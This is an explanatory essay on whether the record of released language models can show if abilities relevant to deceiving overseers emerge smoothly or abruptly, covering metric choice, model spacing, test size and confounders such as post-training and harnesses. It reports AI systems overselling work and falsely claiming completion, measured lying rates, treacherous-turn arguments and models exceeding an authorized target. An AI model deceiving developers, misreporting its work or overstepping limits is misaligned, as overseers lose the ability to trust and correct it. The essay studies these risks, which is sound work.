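# Can the record of released AI models show whether deception-relevant abilities emerge smoothly or abruptly?

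## What smooth and abrupt emergence mean, and why the difference matters for deception

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers have scaled these models up by increasing their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training tokens (the fragments of words it learns from) or training compute (the arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP). Larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot, such as adding three-digit numbers or following written instructions, and researchers call the arrival of such abilities emergence. They disagree about whether it is smooth or abrupt. In smooth emergence, an ability improves gradually as scale grows, over a range wide enough to include several models with intermediate ability. In abrupt emergence, the ability goes from nearly absent to reliable over a range so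 narrow that no observed model falls in between.

The dispute matters in practice for the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists situational awareness (a grasp of whether the model is in training, under test or in real use), the pursuit of goals, and theory of mind (a representation of what other people believe). If such abilities grow smoothly, a model should be bad at lying before it is good at it, and its overseers should catch some of the bad lies. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes hard to maintain.

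The opposing picture, which *Preparing for a warning shot* associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, includes no such early, clumsy attempt. A weak system behaves well because its operators would otherwise correct it, and it stops behaving well once they no longer can. If the ability to deceive also arrives abruptly, there is no clumsy stage to observe. The same post gives a reason for doubt: developers now retrain and replace models so often that a model expecting to lose its goals might make a poor attempt early. Some of what people see today fits the gradual view. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, themselves list cases of AIs lying and scheming in tests,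 and object that the world did little about them. But nobody can count the lies that worked, and those would be harmful. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) points out that deceiving developers undermines the methods they use to find every other danger.

### The 2022 definition and the metric argument

Most of the debate starts from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have, and that therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper plots published scores against each model's training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose. OpenAI's GPT-3 began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters,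 and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. A flat curve can be badly misleading. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM, which has the same broad design, then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

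Calling an ability "emergent" usually means both that it arrives sharply and that nobody can tell in advance at what scale it will arrive. The second claim doesn't require the first, since a slow rise could also take people by surprise. The natural measure of sharpness is the transition width, the range of scale over which a score climbs from 10% to 90%, in decades (tenfold increases). According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The rise looks abrupt, but GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion, a gap of more than a decade, so the score could have climbed steadily across the gap or leapt at one point inside it.

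In 2023 came a reply from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*: much of the sharpness comes from the scoring. They looked at the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of them appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, and both give a full point or nothing. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is p^L. With twenty steps:

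| Success on each step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | about 82% |

Partial credit rises only from 16 to 19.8, while the all-or-nothing score rises from almost zero to more than 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3 models of four sizes. They kept the models' answers to arithmetic problems fixed and changed only the scoring, from exact match to token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. Under the new scoring, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they added test questions, even the small models beat chance on exact match, which the shorter tests had been too coarse to detect.

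Their illustration also assumes that the per-token loss (minus the logarithm of p) falls as a power of model size. All-or-nothing scoring of an L-token task raises p to the power L, which multiplies this loss by L. On a logarithmic axis of model size, that shifts the whole-task curve to the right without changing its shape, so the rise comes later but is no steeper. If the loss falls with the square root of size, for instance, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about a 2.7-decade increase in size for both a one-token and a twenty-token task. For the rise to look abrupt under this law, there must also be too few test questions or too few large models, and Schaeffer and colleagues name both as contributing causes.

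Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, did not dispute the arithmetic. He had little reason to, since the 2022 paper had already reported six BIG-Bench tasks on which the loss improves among small models whose accuracy stays near chance. He objected that the exact answer is what matters, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help. A smooth substitute score would matter a great deal if it let researchers predict when the exact score will rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. He added that some jumps remain when the metric changes, as in transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink.

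*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. Berti and colleagues object to token edit distance because an answer of 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 is one token away from the correct 9724 but wrong by 7,000. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tests at successive points in training showed a tipping point in two continuous scores as well as in accuracy. Schaeffer suggested in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that people could perhaps stop worrying that large models are unpredictable. His paper does not support that conclusion, because it claims only that some of the published examples are products of the analysis and allows that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

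### Deception as a task with many steps

For deception, the right score depends on whether one wants to estimate harm or get a warning. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* says that to deceive its makers through training, a model must work out what they want, plan the deception, tell training from deployment, and mislead them at the right moments. One slip can expose the rest, so the harm depends on the whole-task score, in line with Wei's view. Scores on the separate steps might give a warning if they improve steadily before the whole task succeeds. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete whose jump gets steadily higher while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. He adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows beforehand how to split the work into predictable parts.

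Warning is another matter. A model with a success rate of 0.80 per step fails 99 twenty-step deceptions in 100, and each failure is something an overseer might notice. Here the step-by-step scores are the useful ones, if somebody is measuring them. (The multiplication is only a rough guide. A liar can sometimes repair a slip, and overseers miss things, which cuts the number of steps that really have to go right.)

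All this assumes that the model tries. Propensity is how often a model does something, as distinct from whether it can. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that, in a low-trust setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied 9.38% of the time when lying was merely useful and 87.50% when the prompt instructed it to deceive. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.12% and 85.94%. The two models lied at similar rates when instructed to, even though their rates differed more than fivefold without the instruction. The instructed prompt also supplied a deceptive role and worked examples, so the increases can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

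An ability that improves smoothly can still produce an abrupt change in propensity. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains how in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. In his example, human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deception they miss 6.5, and a deception they catch 1. Deception then scores higher on average only if it works more than 10 times in 11, or about 91%. A model shaped by such ratings would never deceive at a success rate of 90% and would always deceive at 92%. In the twenty-step task, the model would not try to deceive until its per-step rate reached about 99.5%, so there would be no attempts to catch as the rate rose from 0.80 to that point. Steinhardt expects a less sharp change in practice, because success rates vary between situations and deception would start in the easy ones. The overselling that Redwood Research describes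 also suggests that real training does not punish every kind of misleading answer this heavily. Even so, his example shows that gradual improvement in an ability does not guarantee early warning.

Test results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and software that determine how much of a model's ability a test brings out. In one set of results that Wei and colleagues gathered, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only in models with at least about 100 billion parameters. A tester who never tried it would have underrated only the large models.

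Post-training, the training a model gets after the initial text-prediction stage, matters at least as much. Most models in public use have had it, and those that haven't are called base models. It includes instruction tuning (practice on tasks phrased as instructions) and reinforcement learning (reward for answers that score well), and it can greatly change the model size at which an ability appears. Instruction tuning at first seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters or more. Another team soon produced similar behavior in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with OpenAI's InstructGPT method to much larger models.

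### Size, training time and release date

"Deception emerges with scale" can mean that larger models are better at deception, that a single model gets better at it during training, or that newer models are better at it than older ones. People confuse these claims without noticing. The AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff reported that newer models do much better than earlier ones on false-belief and deception tasks. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as a deception capability that appeared "as a function of model scale", and reasons that, if so, every future model past the threshold will develop it. But Hagendorff compared generations of models. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also differ in data and post-training, and either of these confounders could explain the higher scores. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) more carefully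 describes the finding as a difference in capability between generations, and adds that it does not establish that a deceptive objective arose within the model by itself.

A model's scale can be measured in parameters, training compute or training tokens, and these don't always rise together. The eight GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues tabulate differ in parameters and compute, but all trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its sibling Gopher but took about the same compute, because it trained on four times as many tokens. PaLM at 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion stayed near chance, though both had used more compute. Among these three models, the ability therefore arrives with a later release, even though the later model is smaller. An ability can also jump while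 the parameter count stays fixed. According to Windows on Theory, the original GPT's skill at judging the sentiment of a sentence jumped at some point during its training.

The records relevant to these questions differ mainly in how much else changes with scale. Frontier generations, a developer's successive flagship releases such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, reach the largest scales and are the models people worry about, but they are few and much changes between them. Open-weight families, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, come in several sizes that anyone can download and test, though the developer may keep the training data private or vary the recipe with size. Single-recipe suites use documented data and one published training procedure for every model, so size is nearly all that varies, but their largest models are much smaller than frontier models.

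Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as often as they like during training. Checkpoints can show whether an ability emerges smoothly or abruptly as one model trains, but they give only indirect evidence about what happens as models get larger. Researchers usually have only one training run at each size, and a run's seed, its random starting point, can determine whether the finished model has an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs of small addition models fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score.

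## How gaps between models hide the shape of a curve

Released models give only some of the points on a curve. If no model falls on the part where the score rises, a gradual rise and a sudden one look the same, even in the most favorable case, where the models differ only in scale and a single curve links training compute to the score.

### One curve, two samples

A convenient curve for an ability that goes from absent to reliable is the logistic function, which has an S shape:

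p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − x0)))

Here p is the score, x is training compute in decades, x0 is the midpoint, where the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging gives k(x − x0) = ln(p / (1 − p)). At a score of 90% the right-hand side is ln 9, about 2.197, and at 10% it is −2.197. The distance in x between those two scores is the transition width:

width = 2 ln 9 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

So a curve with k = 4.39 rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. Here is that curve sampled with two sets of models.

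| Sample | Compute relative to the midpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, 100 times apart | 1/10 | 1.2% |
| | 10 times | 98.8% |
| Five models, each double the last | 1/4 | 7% |
| | 1/2 | 21% |
| | equal | 50% |
| | 2 times | 79% |
| | 4 times | 93% |

The ability's emergence would look abrupt to someone who saw only the first two models and smooth to someone who saw only the other five.

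Two models can easily miss a climb. If their sizes differ by a factor of 100 and the climb spans a factor of 10, the whole climb falls between them half the time. In general, the chance that at least one model lands on the climb is the climb's width divided by the spacing between models, both measured in factors of 10, up to a maximum of 1. Searching many tests for jumps therefore turns up many that are only gaps between models. If 200 abilities each climb over half a factor of 10 on a log scale, and the models in a family are a factor of 10 apart, about 100 of the abilities will show no intermediate score and end up on a list of emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues raise a related concern about BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. With that many combinations, some would look emergent by chance.

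Summary statistics have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench with an "emergence score" devised by the benchmark's developers. It divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighboring models (the square root of the median squared difference). The five models in the table get an emergence score of 3.8, while four models spaced 100 times apart on the same curve, two on each side of the midpoint, get 82. Most of the difference comes from the flat stretches at the two ends of the curve, which only the wider sample includes.

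Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump on purpose. They trained small image classifiers of several sizes on handwritten digits, and accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, scores seemed to jump, and the jump looked sharper when they plotted only a few of the sizes.

### The spacing of real models

OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many. That is a slightly wider gap than the 100-fold one in the example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists language models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that other developers built in between. That still leaves a tenfold gap below GPT-3, and those models came from different projects.

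Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which makes it possible to see what spacing does within one family. The eight sizes are 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The first six gaps are each less than half a decade. The last is 1.13 decades, more than a third of the whole range. (Because all eight models trained on the same number of tokens, compute rises roughly in proportion to parameters, so decades of one are about the same as decades of the other.)

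The thresholds people quote for emergence depend on this spacing. Wei and colleagues list the scale at which each ability emerges. Of their six GPT-3 entries, one is at 13 billion parameters and five are at 175 billion, the sizes on either side of that last gap. A threshold of 175 billion means only that the ability became visible somewhere above the next smaller model tested, which may be less than a tenth of the size. PaLM's threshold of 540 billion on Word in Context has a similar gap below it, because the next smaller PaLM has 62 billion.

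Leaving one model out of a family can make an ability seem to emerge more abruptly. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2023, OpenAI's public service offered only four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues had reported two-digit addition scores of about 4%, 5%, 12% and 100% for those sizes, which looks like a jump at the end. They had also reported a score of 56% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which the service did not offer.

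Developers now release models every few months, which makes the recent frontier look much denser, but these releases fill gaps in the curve only if they use different amounts of compute. Suppose ten models come out in one year. Five use about a third of the compute at the midpoint of our one-decade curve and score 10%, and the other five use about three times the midpoint compute and score 90%. These ten models give no more information about the curve's shape than two would, because they fall at only two points on it. If the smaller models came out alongside the larger ones, a plot against release date would zigzag between the two scores.

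How abrupt a rise looks over time also depends on how fast compute grows. If an ability rises over a tenfold increase in compute, the rise takes a year when frontier compute grows tenfold a year, and four months when it grows tenfold in four months. Overseers care about this duration because it is how long they have to react, but it reflects how fast developers spend on compute as well as how the ability scales.

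### What a jump and an intermediate score can prove

A jump and an intermediate score are not equally informative. If the score never falls as scale rises, and one model scores below 10% and the next above 90%, then the transition from 10% to 90% must be narrower than the gap in scale between them. The two scores set no lower limit on its width. A jump between models 100 times apart in scale could therefore reflect a climb over nearly that whole range or a true step.

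A mathematically smooth formula doesn't set a minimum width for the climb either. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' power law for the loss, the width in decades of model size is about 1.34 divided by the exponent. With an exponent of 10, the climb takes 0.13 decades, or an increase in size of about a third, and hardly any family has models that close together. The curve would have no break, but an overseer would see the ability arrive abruptly.

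Two intermediate scores set a lower limit on the width of the climb. If models 0.6 decades apart score 21% and 79%, the climb from 10% to 90% must take longer than 0.6 decades. In the five-model sample above, the models just outside them are 1.2 decades apart and score 7% and 93%, so the width lies between 0.6 and 1.2 decades, whatever the curve's exact formula. One intermediate score is weaker evidence, because a model could land on a very steep climb by luck. But with models a decade apart, a model would land on a climb 0.05 decades wide only one time in twenty, so a single intermediate score still counts strongly against a step, provided that it is not a product of noise.

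The GPT-3 family shows how much we can learn from these limits. The table uses the scores Brown and colleagues report for each model size, and the widths are calculated from those scores. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge test.

| Task and number of worked examples in the prompt | Smallest and largest models scoring 10% to 90% | Transition width, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 64 examples | 350 million (16%) and 175 billion (71%) | at least 2.7 |
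| Two-digit addition, none | 13 billion (15%) and 175 billion (77%) | at least 1.1 |
| Two-digit addition, 1 example | 2.7 billion (12%) and 13 billion (73%) | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Two-digit addition, 50 examples | 6.7 billion (12%) and 13 billion (56%) | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Three-digit addition, 1 example | 13 billion (15%) and 175 billion (66%) | at least 1.1 |
| Three-digit addition, 50 examples | only 175 billion (80%) | no limit either way |

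The family's models are easily spaced closely enough to show the climb on TriviaQA, where seven of the eight fall on it. On three-digit addition with 50 examples, the case people usually cite as a jump, the scores don't limit how narrow or wide the climb could be. The 13-billion-parameter model scores just under 10% and the largest model scores below 90%, so the climb from 10% to 90% may start anywhere between those two models and end at any size beyond the largest.

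When the same models get the same problems with one example in the prompt instead of 50, the width of the curve is more than a factor of ten. Oddly, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with 50 on both kinds of addition. The one-example result doesn't prove that the 50-example curve is equally wide, but it does make a step in arithmetic ability itself less plausible. The number of examples is part of elicitation, and a tester who tries only one prompt could easily mistake an effect of that prompt for a property of the model.

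### Smooth averages of hidden steps

Intermediate scores can still mislead, because most tests average over many items. Suppose a test has ten equally weighted subtasks, and a model either always succeeds at a subtask or always fails. Models gain the first subtask at 0.05 decades of compute above the smallest model, the second at 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Five models, each with twice the compute of the one before, score as follows. The fourth column gives a one-decade logistic curve with its midpoint half a decade above the smallest model.

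| Compute | Subtasks mastered | Average score | Logistic curve | Score on a task that needs all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 times | 3 | 30% | 29% | 0% |
| 4 times | 6 | 60% | 61% | 0% |
| 8 times | 9 | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| 16 times | 10 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The average score is made entirely of steps, but for the three middle models it is within five points of a smooth curve. The last column matters most for deception. If deceiving overseers required all ten subtasks at once, the first four models would be unable to do it and the fifth would be fully able, even though the average rose steadily.

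Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that neural networks actually learn this way. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as facts or simple skills, each of which a model either has or doesn't. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness falls off as a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a fraction of the training text proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α. A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs a later one. The frequencies of those later quanta add up to a total proportional to n^−α, which shrinks smoothly as n grows. So the average loss can fall along a smooth power law even though the model learns each quantum in a jump.

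The theory also implies that the jumps spread out. If a model needs to see a quantum some fixed number of times to learn it, learning the k-th quantum takes k^(α+1) times as much data as learning the first. With α = 0.4, the tenth takes about 25 times as much, and the hundredth about 630 times.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker that selected one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some subtasks appeared in the data far more often than others. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell smoothly with more parameters, more data or more training, but each subtask had its own rough threshold, below which the networks failed it and above which they solved it.

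That result shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that language works this way, since the researchers had built the problem out of separate subtasks. To study language, they used Pythia, a suite of models of many sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. They measured the loss on about ten million individual tokens, using models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it dropped at several. They call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many.

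The polygenic tokens could depend on many quanta that models learn at different sizes, or there could be no quanta and only gradual improvement, which Michaud and colleagues admit may be the simpler explanation. The sharp drops in loss on the abrupt tokens might also be noise, and the loss might fall smoothly if averaged over several training runs at each size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

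If Michaud and colleagues are right, an ability that needs one quantum, or several learned close together, would emerge abruptly, while one whose quanta are learned far apart would improve gradually. They suggest that researchers might forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. To do this for deception, researchers would first have to work out which skills it requires, and the skills listed in the literature (situational awareness, theory of mind and so on) are much broader than a single quantum.

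A model can also change gradually while its score jumps. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that did badly on both training and test problems, then suddenly mastered the task. Before the jump, they had gradually acquired what the paper calls "quiet" internal features, which did not yet show in their performance. The same model can therefore appear to improve smoothly or abruptly, depending on whether researchers measure the whole test, one subtask or the network's internal workings.

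Reporting each subtask's score separately would help. In the ten-subtask example, the second model would get full marks on three subtasks and zero on the other seven, whereas under the smooth curve it would score around 29% on each. A 100-question test with ten questions per subtask could distinguish these two cases. It could not show whether performance on each subtask jumped in a single step or rose over a short range, because ten questions are too few to detect the start of a rise.

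### The floor of a small test

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all of 100 independent questions is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so a score of zero on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. For ten questions this gives 30%, but the exact limit is about 26%.

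On the same one-decade logistic curve, a model with a tenth of the midpoint compute has a true score of 1.2%, and it would get nothing right on a 100-question test about 29% of the time. A model with half the midpoint compute would score about 21%. Someone who tested only these two could see the ability go from zero to 21% with a fivefold increase in compute, even though the smaller model already had it to a small degree. A small test can miss the lower part of the curve and make a gradual start look sudden.

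GPT-3's arithmetic results show how much a larger test can reveal. Brown and colleagues asked every model 2,000 questions of each kind. On three-digit addition with 50 examples in the prompt, the eight models, from smallest to largest, answered about 3, 9, 6, 11, 15, 18, 168 and 1,608 questions correctly. Always answering 999, the most likely sum, would get about two of the 2,000 right. So the smallest model did about as well as guessing, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model, with 18 right, clearly did better.

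On a test of 100 questions, each of the first six models would have averaged less than one correct answer, so the scores would have been zeros and ones, then 8, then 80. The larger test shows a slow rise over a roughly 50-fold increase in parameters, where the smaller test would have shown a flat line. The score still accelerates afterward, rising about ninefold between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, less than a doubling in size.

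Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as 1 divided by the number of questions, so a test of 100 questions can't produce a score between zero and 1%. They warn that this limit affects all-or-nothing scoring most. Detecting the first signs of a multi-step ability therefore takes more questions than testing the separate steps, although multi-step questions usually cost more to write and run.

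Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. Brown and colleagues tested their models on ANLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets 33%. With 1,500 questions in the hardest round, they estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. With 50 examples in the prompt, the seven smaller models scored between 33% and 36%, and the largest scored 40%. An improvement of a point or two among the smaller models would have been indistinguishable from noise.

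Tests of deception-relevant abilities often have two possible answers, for instance when a model must say whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Guessing gets 50% on average. On 100 questions, a model that only guesses will usually score from 40% to 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 58% would also score in that range about 70% of the time, and a tester would then have no good reason to say it could do the task at all.

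## What else changes between frontier generations

The calculations so far assumed that models differ only in scale, but successive flagship models always differ in other ways too. OpenAI attributes its current flagship to years of research and major investment in pre-training (the initial text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Any of these could raise a score without an increase in scale. Five confounders matter most: training data, architecture, post-training, elicitation, and inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer).

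Outsiders can correct for these changes only if developers disclose them, and most disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, 34 of which concern how the company built its flagship model. One company met all 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met three at most, and Mistral and Midjourney met none. The only one of the 34 that a large majority met was naming their computing supplier.

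The average score across all 100 criteria fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the criteria and made others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published the training compute of its flagship in 2024 and withheld the figure in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

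### Data, architecture and post-training

Developers increasingly choose training data with tests in mind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, collect examples from technical reports. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instruction data into the pre-training text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pre-training text to resemble question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by checking the effect on benchmark scores. Outsiders can rarely find out whether closed models were trained in similar ways. No company in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Training data also matter for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test. Newer training text presumably contains more writing about AI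 safety tests, so a newer model might recognize a test because it has read about similar ones, regardless of its size.

The architecture of open-weight models is public, because nobody could run them otherwise. By contrast, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders know very little about the design or training of the big commercial systems. Scaling up can also force a developer to change how it trains. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same stack as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI spread the training over several. That change may not have affected the model's abilities, but it shows how hard it is to make a frontier model larger without changing anything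 else.

The biggest recent change is in post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training compute effectively. The result was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, although the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

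The logistic curve in the previous section climbs from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute. New post-training that gives a tenfold saving could therefore move a model from 10% to 90% with no more pre-training. Plotting the scores of the old and new models against pre-training compute would produce a vertical jump, but that jump would not show how the ability grows with scale.

Post-training can also change propensity. OpenAI tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products, but if the result holds up, a behavior that overseers worry about went from common to absent between two releases, and alignment training is more likely than model size to be the cause.

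### Inference compute and elicitation

A single model can produce very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must figure out by playing, without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

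| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, makes a 45-point difference under the Standard harness and about a 3-point difference under the other. It is also a poor measure of inference compute, since under the Standard harness the run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and the run at maximum effort cost $26,098.

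The harness can also inflate the difference between generations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, a rise of 55 points rather than 92. The other 37 points came from changing the test conditions.

Sol's poor score was also partly due to the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%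 to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI benefits from the more flattering setup, but it also uses those settings in its own products. ARC Prize now reports both figures, the Standard one to compare developers on equal terms and the other to show what a model can do with the context management its developer built. The gain between Sol and Astra is large either way. An overseer concerned about deception would want the higher figure, because a deployed model has its developer's tools. If testers used a plain harness for one generation and a tailored one for the next, a deception-relevant ability could seem to emerge abruptly.

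### Training on the format of a test

Newer models may also do better because they have had more practice with the kind of question a test asks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. The model need not have seen the test questions themselves, so this isn't cheating.

One study compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. At equal pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests,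 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Question format seems to explain most of the MMLU gap. The newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability, without listing the options. Old and new models had been level on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, but the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote those questions as multiple choice. Skill at multiple choice explains this pattern much better than memorized test questions would.

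Practice also changed the apparent scale of emergence. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of pre-training compute and then rose. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 23 times less. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it. The first threshold therefore overestimated the scale at which models acquire this knowledge by more than a factor of ten.

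This bears on the argument that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also scored MMLU with the Brier score, which gives credit according to the probability a model puts on the right answer. The sharp rise remained with this metric, but a little training removed it.

The same correction might work for a deception-relevant ability such as telling tests from real use. If developers allow fine-tuning, a tester could give every model the same practice and then compare them. This wouldn't work for the propensity to deceive, because practice at deceiving would create the behavior the tester wants to measure.

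### Which model is larger?

Even pre-training compute, a horizontal axis for scaling plots, is uncertain at the frontier. If a developer publishes a model's parameter count N and its number of training tokens D, outsiders can calculate compute as roughly 6 × N × D. For most closed models, they have to estimate it from indirect evidence such as spending.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time and got better returns from scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

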